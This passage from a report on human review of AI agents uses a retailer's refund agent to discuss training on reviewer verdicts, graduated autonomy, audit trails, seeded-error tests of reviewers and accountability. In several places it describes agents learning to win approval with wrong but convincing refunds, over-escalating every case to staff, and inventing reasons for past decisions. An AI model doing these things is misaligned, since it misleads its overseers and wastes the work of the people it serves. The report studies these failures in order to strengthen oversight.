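Jiang and colleagues studied an agent that does act, and it improved more. For each confirmed mistake, they cut the conversation off at the first wrong decision and had the model try that step again. They then trained it towards the answer the same model is more likely to give when shown a diagnosis and a tested correction. Over five rounds, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace. Satisfaction among real customers rose from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above.

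But an outside AI model, not the company's staff, found and diagnosed most of the failures. Engineers repaired faulty tools and procedures, and a person approved each release. The results are good evidence that an agent can improve by learning from carefully diagnosed mistakes, but weaker evidence that ordinary reviewers' verdicts would be enough.

Feedback can also make an agent cheaper to run without making it more accurate. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) used employees' feedback on an NVIDIA assistant to train a model that directs questions to the right source. The new model was about a tenth the size of its predecessor and reached 96% accuracy.

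### How verdicts can mislead the agent

When a reviewer approves an error without paying attention, the approval becomes a *false label*, a wrong decision marked as correct. This could happen often, because reviewers miss many errors. In the late-delivery cases, staff upheld four of the 13 wrong refusals. If the retailer trained the agent on their verdicts, almost a third of its examples with a revised date would teach the agent the wrong answer.

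Cleaning the labels helps somewhat. Airbnb used a language model to discard labels that looked unreliable or conflicted with what staff had told the customer. This removed 14.3% of the training examples for search and 34.5% of those for replies. The search then found 70.8% of relevant documents instead of 67.0%, and the references improved, but helpfulness and correctness hardly changed. Without this filter, the live labels gave no better search results than the offline ones. The filter also can't detect the error when a reviewer wrongly approves a refusal and then tells the customer the same thing, because her label and her message agree.

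Missing labels are a separate problem because the retailer learns the right answer only for cases that staff see, and those aren't typical. Staff overturned 28% of the late-delivery refusals that reached them. Refusals that nobody escalated are probably wrong less often, so an agent trained only on escalated cases could become too generous. Staff can supply the missing labels by reviewing random samples of cases.

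*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that checks waybills, the documents that accompany shipments, and does not have this gap. Auditors still decide every case, using the system's answer as a reference, so every case produces a label without extra work. The plan is to let high-confidence cases skip review as accuracy improves, but those cases would stop producing labels, and nobody would notice if the system got worse at them.

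Reviewers also contradict each other, as they did over the storms. An agent trained on both kinds of verdict has no consistent rule to learn, and its answer may depend on how the customer words the claim. Taking the majority verdict, with seven refusals against three refunds, would be little better because nobody has discussed the question. The process owner should decide it and relabel the cases. Some verdicts only seem contradictory because the policy changed between them. Jiang and colleagues keep each failure together with the policy that applied at the time, so the model learns to follow the policy it is given instead of memorising an old one.

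If the retailer rewards the agent for approvals, the agent may learn to produce whatever gets approved, including a wrong refund with a convincing explanation. Airbnb's trial showed a mild version of this. Training on the replies that staff preferred raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the overlap with staff's references from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues kept only preferred replies that staff had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the overlap rose to 0.137. The helpfulness score came partly from a model trained on people's preferences, so some of the larger gain may reflect a closer fit to how that model scores replies.

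Jiang and colleagues had a worse result when they trained their agent to prefer corrected decisions over mistaken ones. The agent began handing customers to staff immediately and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, compared with 94.1% under the method they adopted. Neither experiment showed an agent deceiving its reviewers, but both are reasons to judge a trained agent by results that its training didn't directly reward.

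Customer satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for reviewers' approvals in training the agent. Jiang and colleagues decided against using them because most customers never leave a rating, and those who do may be rating the food or a late courier rather than the agent.

A correction that suits one department can harm another. Suppose the retailer's agent also claims compensation from carriers, whose contracts count delays from the revised date. If the harness stores "ignore any later date" in memory that both tasks share, the agent will miscalculate those claims. Each rule therefore needs a stated scope, and the replay should include cases from every department that uses the agent.

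*Pioneer Agent* (2026) reports similar harm within a single task. A system that retrains small language models added training examples to fix the last few errors of a model that was already 99.3% accurate. The retrained model did worse, so the system went back to the old one. The system also recognised that one of the remaining errors was a mislabelled example and left that example out of the training.

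### Graduated autonomy

*Graduated autonomy* means relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The retailer might let the agent pay $400 claims for photographed transport damage without approval, while staff still approve other refunds of that size. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes agents that run scientific computing jobs, takes this approach. People still approve every job, and the agent could resubmit repaired jobs without approval only once there is evidence that it does this reliably and needs no correction.

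Most proposals base the decision on how often people correct the agent. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) measures this rate separately for each skill, over successive batches of decisions, and still requires a person to authorise each promotion. The retailer should count every verdict that changes the agent's proposal as a correction, including an approval with a new reason, as in the coffee machine case.

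*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a proposal to relax approval once people accept 95% of an agent's actions unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the figure. The earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost gives a better one. If reviewers never block a correct decision, a review is worthwhile when p·d·L > c, which is the same as

**p·d > c/L**

The left side, the error rate times the detection rate, is the share of decisions that reviewers correct, which the retailer can observe directly. For a $400 refund and a $2 review, the right side is 0.5%. A 95% cutoff would let the agent act alone while reviewers were still correcting up to 5% of its decisions. That is ten times the break-even rate if each correction saves the full $400.

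To be 95% confident that the correction rate is below 0.5%, the retailer needs about 600 decisions in a row without a correction. If staff review 20 such decisions a day, that takes 30 working days.

But a low correction rate can also mean that reviewers aren't looking. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, a correction rate of 0.5% implies that the agent gets 3.7% of refunds wrong. Uncorrected, these errors would cost an average of almost $15 across all refunds. Review breaks even at this level, so removing it would save nothing, but catching 60% of errors would save almost $7 per refund. The retailer therefore has to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before it relaxes approval.

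For some actions, the agent can't realistically earn autonomy this way. If a supplier payment is $50,000 and an hour's review costs $30, the break-even correction rate is 0.06%. The retailer would need about 5,000 payments without a correction, which would take almost ten years at ten a week. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends always requiring human approval for irreversible actions and those that could do widespread damage.

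A record also applies only to the agent and task that produced it. A new model version may make different mistakes, even if its average accuracy is higher. The hotel and loan experiments showed that two models from the same family can have very different thresholds for asking a person. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would automatically withdraw an agent's autonomy if a model upgrade pushed an error measure past its limit.

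A new task raises the same problem, because 600 correct damage refunds are no evidence that the agent can detect fraud. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that being good at analysing cases doesn't show that an agent can safely act on its own. It also suggests that demotion may need to be faster than promotion. For the retailer, one serious error might bring back the approval requirement the same day, while the agent would need to build another full record to regain its autonomy.

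If the vendor releases a model every three months and each record takes six weeks to build, resetting everything at each upgrade would keep the agent under full review half the time. The retailer could keep using the old model while the new one builds its record, or shorten the trial if the new model does at least as well on a replay of past cases. A shorter trial is reasonable for refunds, but less so for actions where a single new kind of mistake could do serious damage.

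Learning from verdicts similarly conflicts with earning autonomy, because each round of training produces a new version of the agent. Jiang and colleagues' five rounds produced six versions of their model, and a strict company would want a separate record for each. A written rule about late deliveries should mainly affect late-delivery claims, so the retailer can reset only the record for those claims if the control cases stay stable. Training can change any decision, so a retailer that wants to relax approvals should make most corrections through written rules and save training for occasional releases.

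## Keeping records and testing the reviewers

To find out how many errors its reviewers catch, the retailer needs to keep records that let someone reconstruct a decision, and to test the reviewers on cases whose right answer it already knows.

### What the record must hold

Suppose that six months after the coffee machine refund, the carrier disputes the charge for the damage, and an auditor wants to know why the retailer paid. She can't rely on asking the agent, because a language model may invent a plausible reason for an old decision. She needs an audit trail that contains the following:

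| What to record | For the coffee machine | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | The refund agent's release number, model and instructions | The retailer may have replaced all three since |
| Person or role the agent acted for | The process owner for returns | To find out who gave the agent its authority |
| Inputs | The message, photograph, order and delivery record as they were that day | The carrier may have changed its record |
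| Proposed action | $400, booked as a change of mind | To see what the reviewer changed |
| Executed action | $400, booked as transport damage, with the payment reference | To check that the payment matched the approval |
| Policy version | The returns policy in force that day | A later policy might forbid the refund |
| Case file as shown | Everything on the screen, and which documents she opened | A fact in a database didn't help her if she couldn't see it |
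| Reviewer and time spent | Her name, opened at 9:56, decided at 10:00 | To know whom to ask, and whether she had time to check |
| Verdict and reason | Approved with a change: "crack runs from a crushed corner" | To judge her reasoning |
| Outcome | The carrier paid, then disputed the charge | To learn whether the decision was right |

The Gradient Institute's *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for Australia's industry department, adds that the log should identify each running copy of an agent and link it to a named owner. If three sub-agents and two employees share a login called "refunds", nobody can tell later which of them paid a particular refund. The log should also include the messages agents send each other.

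Even a complete log may not reveal a single cause. One agent might round a delivery date to the nearest week because it only needs an estimate, and another might then treat the rounded date as exact. The institute says that harm caused by several reasonable steps like these can be attributed only to the agents together.

A company can test its audit trail before a dispute arises. The institute suggests picking completed cases and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. It would measure the reviewers' accuracy, speed and confidence. The retailer could try this with ten old refunds and a specialist who handled none of them.

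### Protecting the record and deleting personal data

The people who run the agent may have a reason to change the log after an expensive mistake, so they should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. Each entry can also include a fingerprint of the one before it, so that if someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could still hide the change by recalculating all the later fingerprints. To detect this, the system can send the latest fingerprint every evening to the auditor, who keeps it where the engineers can't reach it.

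Fingerprints don't help if an entry was false from the start or never written. The auditor should therefore compare the log with the payment provider's statement, which should contain exactly one payment for each refund in the log.

A detailed log is also a privacy risk because it holds customers' addresses, complaints and photographs of their kitchens, as well as a minute-by-minute account of the specialists' work. Keeping the original record makes it possible to correct later mistakes, but that record does more harm if it leaks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses this conflict for the histories that agents keep as memory, and the argument applies equally to audit trails. The book recommends controlled access, rules for removing sensitive fields and a retention period for every kind of record. Some data, such as full card numbers, shouldn't go into the log at all, since the auditor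 can identify a card from its last four digits.

Deleting personal data would break the chain of fingerprints if the data were part of it. The retailer can store the photograph and message separately and put only their fingerprints in the log. When the retention period ends, it can delete the files without breaking the chain. Someone could recover short data, such as a phone number, from its fingerprint by trying every possible value. The harness should therefore add a long random code to such data before calculating the fingerprint, and delete the code along with the data.

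When the retailer deletes the records of a claim, it also has to delete any copies, which may be in a note in the agent's memory, a training example or a test case for reviewers. Once the photograph is deleted, the auditor can see that the specialist found transport damage but can't check whether she was right. The retailer should therefore keep photographs at least as long as carriers can dispute a charge, if the law allows it, and log each deletion so that nobody mistakes a missing file for a sign of tampering.

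### Why a log of clicks isn't evidence of judgment

A record with a name, a time and a verdict can look complete even if the reviewer never thought about the case. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes employers that used automated scores to select job applicants. They required hiring managers to review the scores and choose candidates by hand, and argued that this made human involvement meaningful. But they couldn't consistently demonstrate how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates, and sometimes didn't intervene in those cases at all.

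According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the regulator's updated draft guidance expects the reviewer to have real authority, understand the basis of the automated output and be able to challenge it. A click isn't evidence of any of these, even if it selects a reason from a menu. A written reason is better evidence, especially if it mentions a detail of the case, such as the crushed corner.

Sometimes a reviewer's click has no effect on what the system does. Stephanie Jarmak, who wrote *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, audited her own approval queue and found that scripts could bypass it because components were missing. Another of her checks, meant to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, blocked nothing when a program it depended on wasn't installed.

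She recommends breaking each part of a gate on purpose, in an isolated copy of the system. The retailer's engineers could reject a refund, let an approval expire, change the amount after approval and shut down the review queue. After each step they would check whether any money had moved in the test payment system. They should repeat the exercise whenever they change the harness.

### Seeded errors, step by step

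The gate may work perfectly even if the reviewer misses most errors. Measuring the reviewer's detection rate from ordinary cases is slow because few of them are wrong. At a 2% error rate, an expert would have to recheck about 5,000 escalated refunds to find 100 wrong ones, which would take 333 hours at four minutes each. A smaller sample is nearly useless. In an illustration from Jarmak's book, a sample contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

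A *seeded error* is a known wrong decision placed among real ones to test whether reviewers catch it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, which they call "canaries", and so does the Gradient Institute. The retailer could run them in six steps.

1. **Choose the errors.** The tester collects mistakes that the agent has really made, such as counting from the wrong date or paying for damage that the customer caused.
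2. **Build the case.** An expert writes a complete case file with an order, a message, a photograph and the agent's proposal. A second expert confirms that the proposal is wrong and that a careful reviewer could discover this from the file.
3. **Prevent harm.** The case gets a hidden mark that tells the payment gateway to refuse it and the messaging system to send nothing. Before using any seeded case on staff, an engineer approves one and checks that no money moves. The mark also keeps the case out of the accounts, the agent's memory and its training data.
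4. **Place it.** The harness inserts seeded cases at random times, on busy days as well as quiet ones. Five a day among 240 real cases is about 2%.
5. **Score the verdict.** A rejection counts as a catch only if the reviewer gives the right reason or asks for the document that reveals the error. Otherwise someone who rejects cases at random would get credit for luck.
6. **Debrief.** Soon after the verdict, the reviewer learns that the case was a test and sees where the error was. She can object if she thinks it was unfair.

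The tester should also seed some correct refunds that look suspicious, such as two valid claims from one customer in a week. Otherwise a specialist could get a perfect score by rejecting anything odd.

After 20 working days, the three specialists have seen 100 seeded errors. If they caught 60, their detection rate is plausibly between 50% and 70%. Reviewing a $400 refund breaks even at a detection rate of 25%, so the retailer can be fairly sure that review is worthwhile. If they had caught 20, the range would be about 13% to 29%, which includes the break-even rate, and the retailer would need more tests. Reviewing the 100 cases takes less than seven hours, so most of the time spent on testing is the experts' time building the cases.

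The result also depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose the specialists catch 90% of wrong amounts and 30% of wrong dates. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 60%. But if 80% of the agent's real errors are wrong dates and the rest are wrong amounts, the specialists catch only 42% of the real errors. The retailer should therefore report a rate for each kind of error and weight the rates by how often each kind occurs in the agent's real work. It can estimate those frequencies from random audits.

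### What airports have learned from testing screeners

Airports have used seeded errors for at least two decades. Their method, *threat image projection*, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the security officer (the screener) presses a button to report the item, and tells her at once whether it was fictional. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the added image. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, finds it in a 1964 text by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

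People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and few screeners ever see a real bomb. Airports typically add fictional items to 1% to 4% of bags, both to measure screeners' detection and to keep them expecting a bomb. Similarly, the retailer's five seeded errors a day would double the number of wrong cases its specialists see, which might improve their detection. But if the retailer tested them heavily for one week and then stopped, the result would probably overstate how well they detect errors in the following months.

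Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). The tests were taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners with better projection scores also found more of the real items. A typical screener would have about a 79% chance of passing a covert test, and a screener whose score was one standard deviation higher would have about an 85% chance.

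But screeners found more of the projected items than the smuggled ones. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who detects 90% of projections shouldn't be expected to detect 90% of real threats. The retailer should likewise treat a 60% score on seeded refunds as optimistic until it has compared that score with the share of real errors reviewers catch. The score is more dependable for tracking whether detection improves or declines, as long as the seeded cases stay equally difficult.

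Projections have also helped researchers study fatigue at work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which the share of items detected fell by 2% after ten minutes under a high workload, then fell faster as the shift went on. This early drop is much smaller than the formula for the simulated reviewer who tires would give, though searching X-ray images is very different from reading case files.

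### Whether reviewers learn to spot the tests

A seeded error measures attention to real cases only if reviewers can't recognise it as a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After correcting for the mix of easier and harder images in the sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat item seemed to pass through another object or lay at an impossible angle. Others showed a placement no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

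Screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the system projected the item onto loose things in a tray, but only 8% when it placed the item inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest using bags more often but not exclusively, because screeners might stop looking carefully at trays if test items appeared only in bags. Another option is to prepare the whole image in advance and check it before use.

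Seeded cases, the fake ones used to test reviewers, shouldn't contain obvious giveaways such as a $4,000 refund for a $400 machine. They also need ordinary order numbers, believable delivery times and messages that sound like real customers. The retailer can fake a whole case more easily than an airport can, because an airport screener may be able to see the actual bag. To check that the seeded cases are realistic, the tester can mix them with real ones, ask an expert to pick out the fakes, and rewrite any she identifies.

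Reviewers can also memorise the tests. Over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose and the differences between screeners' scores shrank. The screeners may have improved, or they may have got used to the images. A screener who took an average number of tests throughout would have had about 2,760. The tests used roughly 500 objects at any time, each shown from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images once the average score approaches 90%. The retailer seeds 1,250 cases a year, and its specialists will probably tell each other about the memorable ones.

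Covert tests are harder to recognise because they go through the ordinary process. An employee could file a false claim from a private email address, with the refund going to a card the retailer controls. This also tests the agent and the selection rule. If the agent pays a false $40 claim without escalating it, the reviewers had no chance to catch it.

### Being fair to the people tested

Staff should know that the retailer tests them, even though they don't know which cases are tests. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew they were being tested. The loss of trust from secret testing would probably outweigh the gain in accuracy, and the secrecy would have to end at the first debriefing anyway.

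Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise people according to their scores. These consequences are fair only if the scores reflect real differences between people rather than luck.

To measure this, Buser and colleagues repeatedly split each screener's tests into two random halves and checked whether screeners who did well in one half also did well in the other. The result is a *reliability* between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication and 0.8 where a score has consequences for someone. On average, a screener needed 125 tests to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. In the last six months of the study, when scores were high and similar, no screener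 had taken enough tests to reach 0.9.

These numbers won't transfer exactly to three returns specialists, but they are a reason not to judge anyone by one bad week. With five seeded errors a day, each specialist gets about eight a week. A specialist who catches 60% on average will catch three or fewer out of eight in about one week out of six, by chance alone. She would need about six months to see 214 seeded errors.

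Until then, the retailer can use a missed test to help the reviewer rather than punish her. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding with a break, a change of task or retraining. If all three specialists miss the same seeded error, the problem is probably in the case file or the policy.

### Checking decisions that nobody reviewed

Estimating how many of the agent's 1,760 unreviewed decisions a day are wrong requires a random sample of them, because seeded errors don't measure this. If an expert checks 60 of these decisions and finds one wrong, the best estimate for the whole day is 1,760/60, or about 29 wrong decisions.

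The plausible range is much wider, from about 1 to 157 wrong decisions. The minimum is 1 because the expert has already found one. At the maximum, 8.9% of the decisions would be wrong, and about one in 40 samples of 60 decisions would still contain no more than one error.

Even if the retailer checks 300 decisions and finds no errors, it can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1%, according to Lonkar's formula for error-free samples. An error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 18 wrong decisions a day.

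A month of checking gives a much more precise estimate. At 60 a day for 20 days, the expert checks 1,200 decisions. If 20 are wrong, the estimate is still about 29 a day, but the range narrows to between 18 and 45, provided the error rate stays roughly constant. The work takes 80 hours and costs $2,400 at $30 an hour.

The expert will miss some errors too. If she catches only 60% of them, an apparent total of 29 is really about 49. She should decide each case from the original records before seeing what the agent did, and some of her cases should be seeded with known errors.

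A random sample may contain few of the decisions that matter most. Suppose 260 of the 1,760 decisions are refusals and 1,500 are payments. A random sample of 60 would include only about nine refusals. The expert could instead check 30 of each. If she finds three wrong refusals and no wrong payments, the estimate is 26 wrong refusals a day. She has to estimate the errors in each group separately, because applying the combined rate of three errors in 60 to all 1,760 decisions would give 88.

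### Measures of review quality and how people can game them

The Gradient Institute wants companies to track six measures. All are useful, but a person under pressure can improve each one without making the reviews better.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Age of cases in the queue | Too few reviewers | Send cases back for unnecessary information to restart the clock |
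| Approvals per hour | Rushed reviews | Take the easy cases and leave the rest |
| Time per case | Whether a real check was possible | Leave the file open during a coffee break |
| Escalation rate | A change in the agent or the selection rule | Raise the money limit so that fewer cases qualify |
| Override rate | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the agent | Reject harmless cases or correct trivial wording |
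| Detection of seeded errors | Whether reviewers notice mistakes | Use easy tests, or warn colleagues about them |

The measures are harder to game when the retailer combines them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. That could reflect fatigue or growing skill, and the seeded errors help to distinguish them. If reviews fall from four minutes to two and the specialists still catch 60% of the seeded errors, they have become more efficient, but if they catch only 30%, they are skipping something. A study of 1,706 airport screeners (CASRA, 2024) likewise recorded both the share of projected items they detected and the time they took.

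A low override rate isn't a sufficient reason to remove a checkpoint. The opinion piece in The Business Times notes that a checkpoint where people rarely intervene may still be necessary for audit or accountability.

The institute also proposes a comparison that uses past cases instead of invented ones. Experts judge a set of cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answers, and the company compares their judgments with what reviewers caught under their normal workload. Suppose the retailer's experts spend 20 minutes on each of 300 reviewed refunds and find six wrong proposals, of which the specialists had stopped four. Six errors are far too few to estimate a detection rate, since the plausible range would run from 22% to 96%. But if both missed errors involve a date that the carrier had revised, the retailer can seed errors of that kind in its next test.

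It can then give the two missed cases to another specialist and allow her 20 minutes for each. If she finds the errors, the reviewers probably need more time. If she doesn't, they need better training or a better case file. Extra time won't reveal a fact that is missing from the file, so the experts have to work from the original records.

The person who runs these tests shouldn't be the process owner or report to her. The process owner may have introduced the agent and promised savings from it, so a low detection rate or a high error rate would reflect badly on her. She could improve the results without falsifying anything, by choosing obvious errors, running the tests in a quiet week, or deciding afterwards that the cases people missed were unfair. In a large company, internal audit can run the tests. A smaller one could ask a manager from another department.

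An outside tester may not know enough about returns to build convincing cases, so the process owner's experts have to help. They can write 200 seeded cases and agree on the right answers in advance. The tester then chooses which cases to use and when, and keeps every result, including results for cases the process owner later disputes.

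## Who answers for a reviewed decision

An audit trail can show that a specialist approved a wrong refund, but it doesn't settle whether she should answer for it. She may have had a misleading case file, too little time or an outdated policy.

### Reviewing, owning, answering and paying

The returns specialist does the review, so she answers for reading the case file, applying the policy and giving an honest verdict. The process owner answers for the process, including which refunds the agent may pay alone, how many reviewers there are and what they see. A senior executive answers to the board, and to a regulator if the business has one, for whether the whole arrangement is sound. The company normally pays for any harm.

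Companies can easily blur these roles by treating the person named on the approval as the answer to all four questions. The American bank JPMorganChase separates two of the roles in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The bank uses "accountability" to mean identifiable human ownership of an agent, its approved use, its controls and the material decisions made through it. It uses "oversight" to mean the ways people and software monitor, challenge or interrupt the agent. On this view, the specialist provides oversight, and the retailer still has to name an owner.

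The bank also advises against thinking of agents as "synthetic employees". Thinking of them that way can make "the agent did it" sound like an explanation. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline denied that it was liable for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal ordered it to pay him about C$812. The case involved no reviewer, and a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a retailer whose agent promises a refund should expect to be held liable too.

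The retailer is still responsible for how it uses an agent rented from a vendor. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), guidelines that the European Commission published in November 2026 define the "deployer" of an AI system as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used, even without technical control. The retailer may be able to recover some losses from the vendor, depending on their contract. Insurance could spread the rest, but Bengio and colleagues describe the methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility for them as being at an early stage.

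### The three lines model

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk according to the *three lines model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is the business, which runs the process and manages its risks. The second line is risk and compliance, which advises, monitors and challenges the business. The third line is internal audit, which reports independently to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs.

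A review loop belongs to the first line. Although the specialist checks the agent's work, she is not in the second line, because she is part of the refund process and the process owner sets her targets. Her approval is therefore not independent assurance. A compliance officer who approves individual refunds is also doing first-line work, so a colleague should monitor the quality of those approvals.

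Companies that provide general-purpose AI models have a similar scheme in an EU code of practice, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets. The code divides responsibility into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, which roughly match the board and the three lines. It doesn't apply to a retailer's use of an agent, but it's worth copying its requirement that the people who hold these responsibilities get the staff, money, information and computing power they need. A process owner has little control over a queue that needs a fourth reviewer if they can't hire one.

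### One wrong refund, and 2,880 of them

Suppose a specialist wrongly approves a $400 refund to a customer who dropped his coffee machine. If 2% of the 240 refunds escalated each day are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, they approve about two wrong refunds a day. The process owner expected and accepted those misses when she designed the process. The specialist should explain what she checked, but one miss is no reason to discipline her unless she approved the refund without checking it.

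A systematic error is different. After the earlier coffee machine case, an engineer told the agent to treat a photographed crack as transport damage. Suppose this instruction is too broad and the agent starts refunding customers for machines they broke themselves. Each day it pays 44 wrong $40 refunds without review and sends six wrong $400 refunds to staff, who stop two. After 60 working days the retailer has paid 2,880 wrong refunds, worth $201,600. Only 240 of them, about 8%, have a reviewer's name attached, although these account for almost half the money.

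| | Answers for, after one wrong $400 refund | Answers for, after the faulty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Returns specialist | What she checked before approving | Whether she reported an error that kept recurring |
| Process owner | Whether the specialist had the time and records to catch it | Approving the instruction, and missing the pattern in 120 rejected refunds |
| Engineer | Whether the screen showed the right facts | Whether she tested the instruction on damage that customers had caused |
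| Risk and compliance | Nothing, unless similar errors recur | Why nobody questioned the rise in damage refunds |
| Internal audit | Nothing | Whether it had examined how the retailer approves such changes |
| Senior executive | Nothing | Explaining the loss to the board, and what will change |
| Retailer | The $400 | The $201,600, less whatever it recovers |

The 120 rejections matter most here. The specialists caught the error twice a day for three months, but nobody made a change in response. A retailer that disciplined them for the other 240 cases would be punishing the only people who had noticed the error.

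This scheme assumes that one company controls every agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "singular governance" and distinguishes it from shared environments, where several organisations agree on rules, and open ones, where no one is in charge. If the carrier's agent gives the refund agent false delivery records, the retailer's process owner answers for relying on them, but she cannot correct the carrier's agent. Only the agreement between the two companies can make someone at the carrier answer for the false records.

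### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people who work with automated systems often become a "moral crumple zone". In her account, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

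One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and operators thought this meant the valve was closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them. The light had the same flaw as the green tick in the web-browsing study, which showed reviewers what the agent had reported rather than what was true.

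In a more recent and less clear-cut example, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Federal investigators concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. It was predictable that someone whose job was to watch a car drive itself for hours would stop paying attention.

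Blaming the reviewer also makes the next error more likely, because the company stops looking for other causes. A retailer can check for other causes by giving other specialists a disguised copy of the missed case on an ordinary working day. If most of them approve it too, the retailer should look at the case file, the policy or the workload. If all of them catch it, the first specialist probably needs help or training.

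### Does requiring oversight make matters worse?

In a 2022 article on 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, Ben Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes flawed systems seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, similarly says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once someone looks over the machine's decisions.

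Green wants institutions to carry the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A private retailer doesn't answer to voters, but its board or risk committee could refuse to count human review as a safeguard until someone has measured how well it works.

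Evidence in earlier sections largely supports his first argument. Paid testers stopped 13.6% of obviously dangerous commands, and professionals who chose among job and loan applicants didn't filter out an AI's bias. But this doesn't mean companies should do without people who answer for decisions.

A named person with real authority can stop harm of a kind nobody predicted. At Knight Capital, someone with clear orders to disconnect the faulty system might have saved the firm hundreds of millions of dollars, even if they were no better than their colleagues at spotting bad trades.

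People affected by a decision also need someone who can listen to them and change it. The patient whose blood test Cigna refused to pay for got the decision overturned only when his case reached an outside reviewer. An automatic appeal would probably have applied the same list again.

These replies are good reasons to have a person who can stop the agent and another who can reverse its decisions, but much weaker reasons to have someone approve 240 refunds a day, since the first two can do their jobs without those approvals. Green's demand for evidence also applies to stopping the agent and to appeals. A company can measure how long its staff take to stop an agent in a drill and count how often appeals succeed.

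His proposal also means that a company keeps its old process while it waits for proof, and the old process may be worse. Returns specialists made mistakes before the company used an agent, and probably nobody measured those either. The fair comparison is between the agent with its reviewers and the people who did the job before.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI for recruiting and managing workers, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The rules would cover an agent that refuses loans, but ordinarily not one that refunds coffee machines, pays invoices or changes shop prices. Since August 2026, retailers in the EU have also had to make sure that customers know they are dealing with an AI system,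 even if it is not high-risk.

Article 14 concerns the design of a high-risk system. Its current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
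- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Knowing about automation bias does not necessarily help people resist it. In the hiring and lending experiment, warning people beforehand that the AI might discriminate made little difference to how they used it. The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data: two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation is important because two people who read the same misleading screen tend to make the same mistake.

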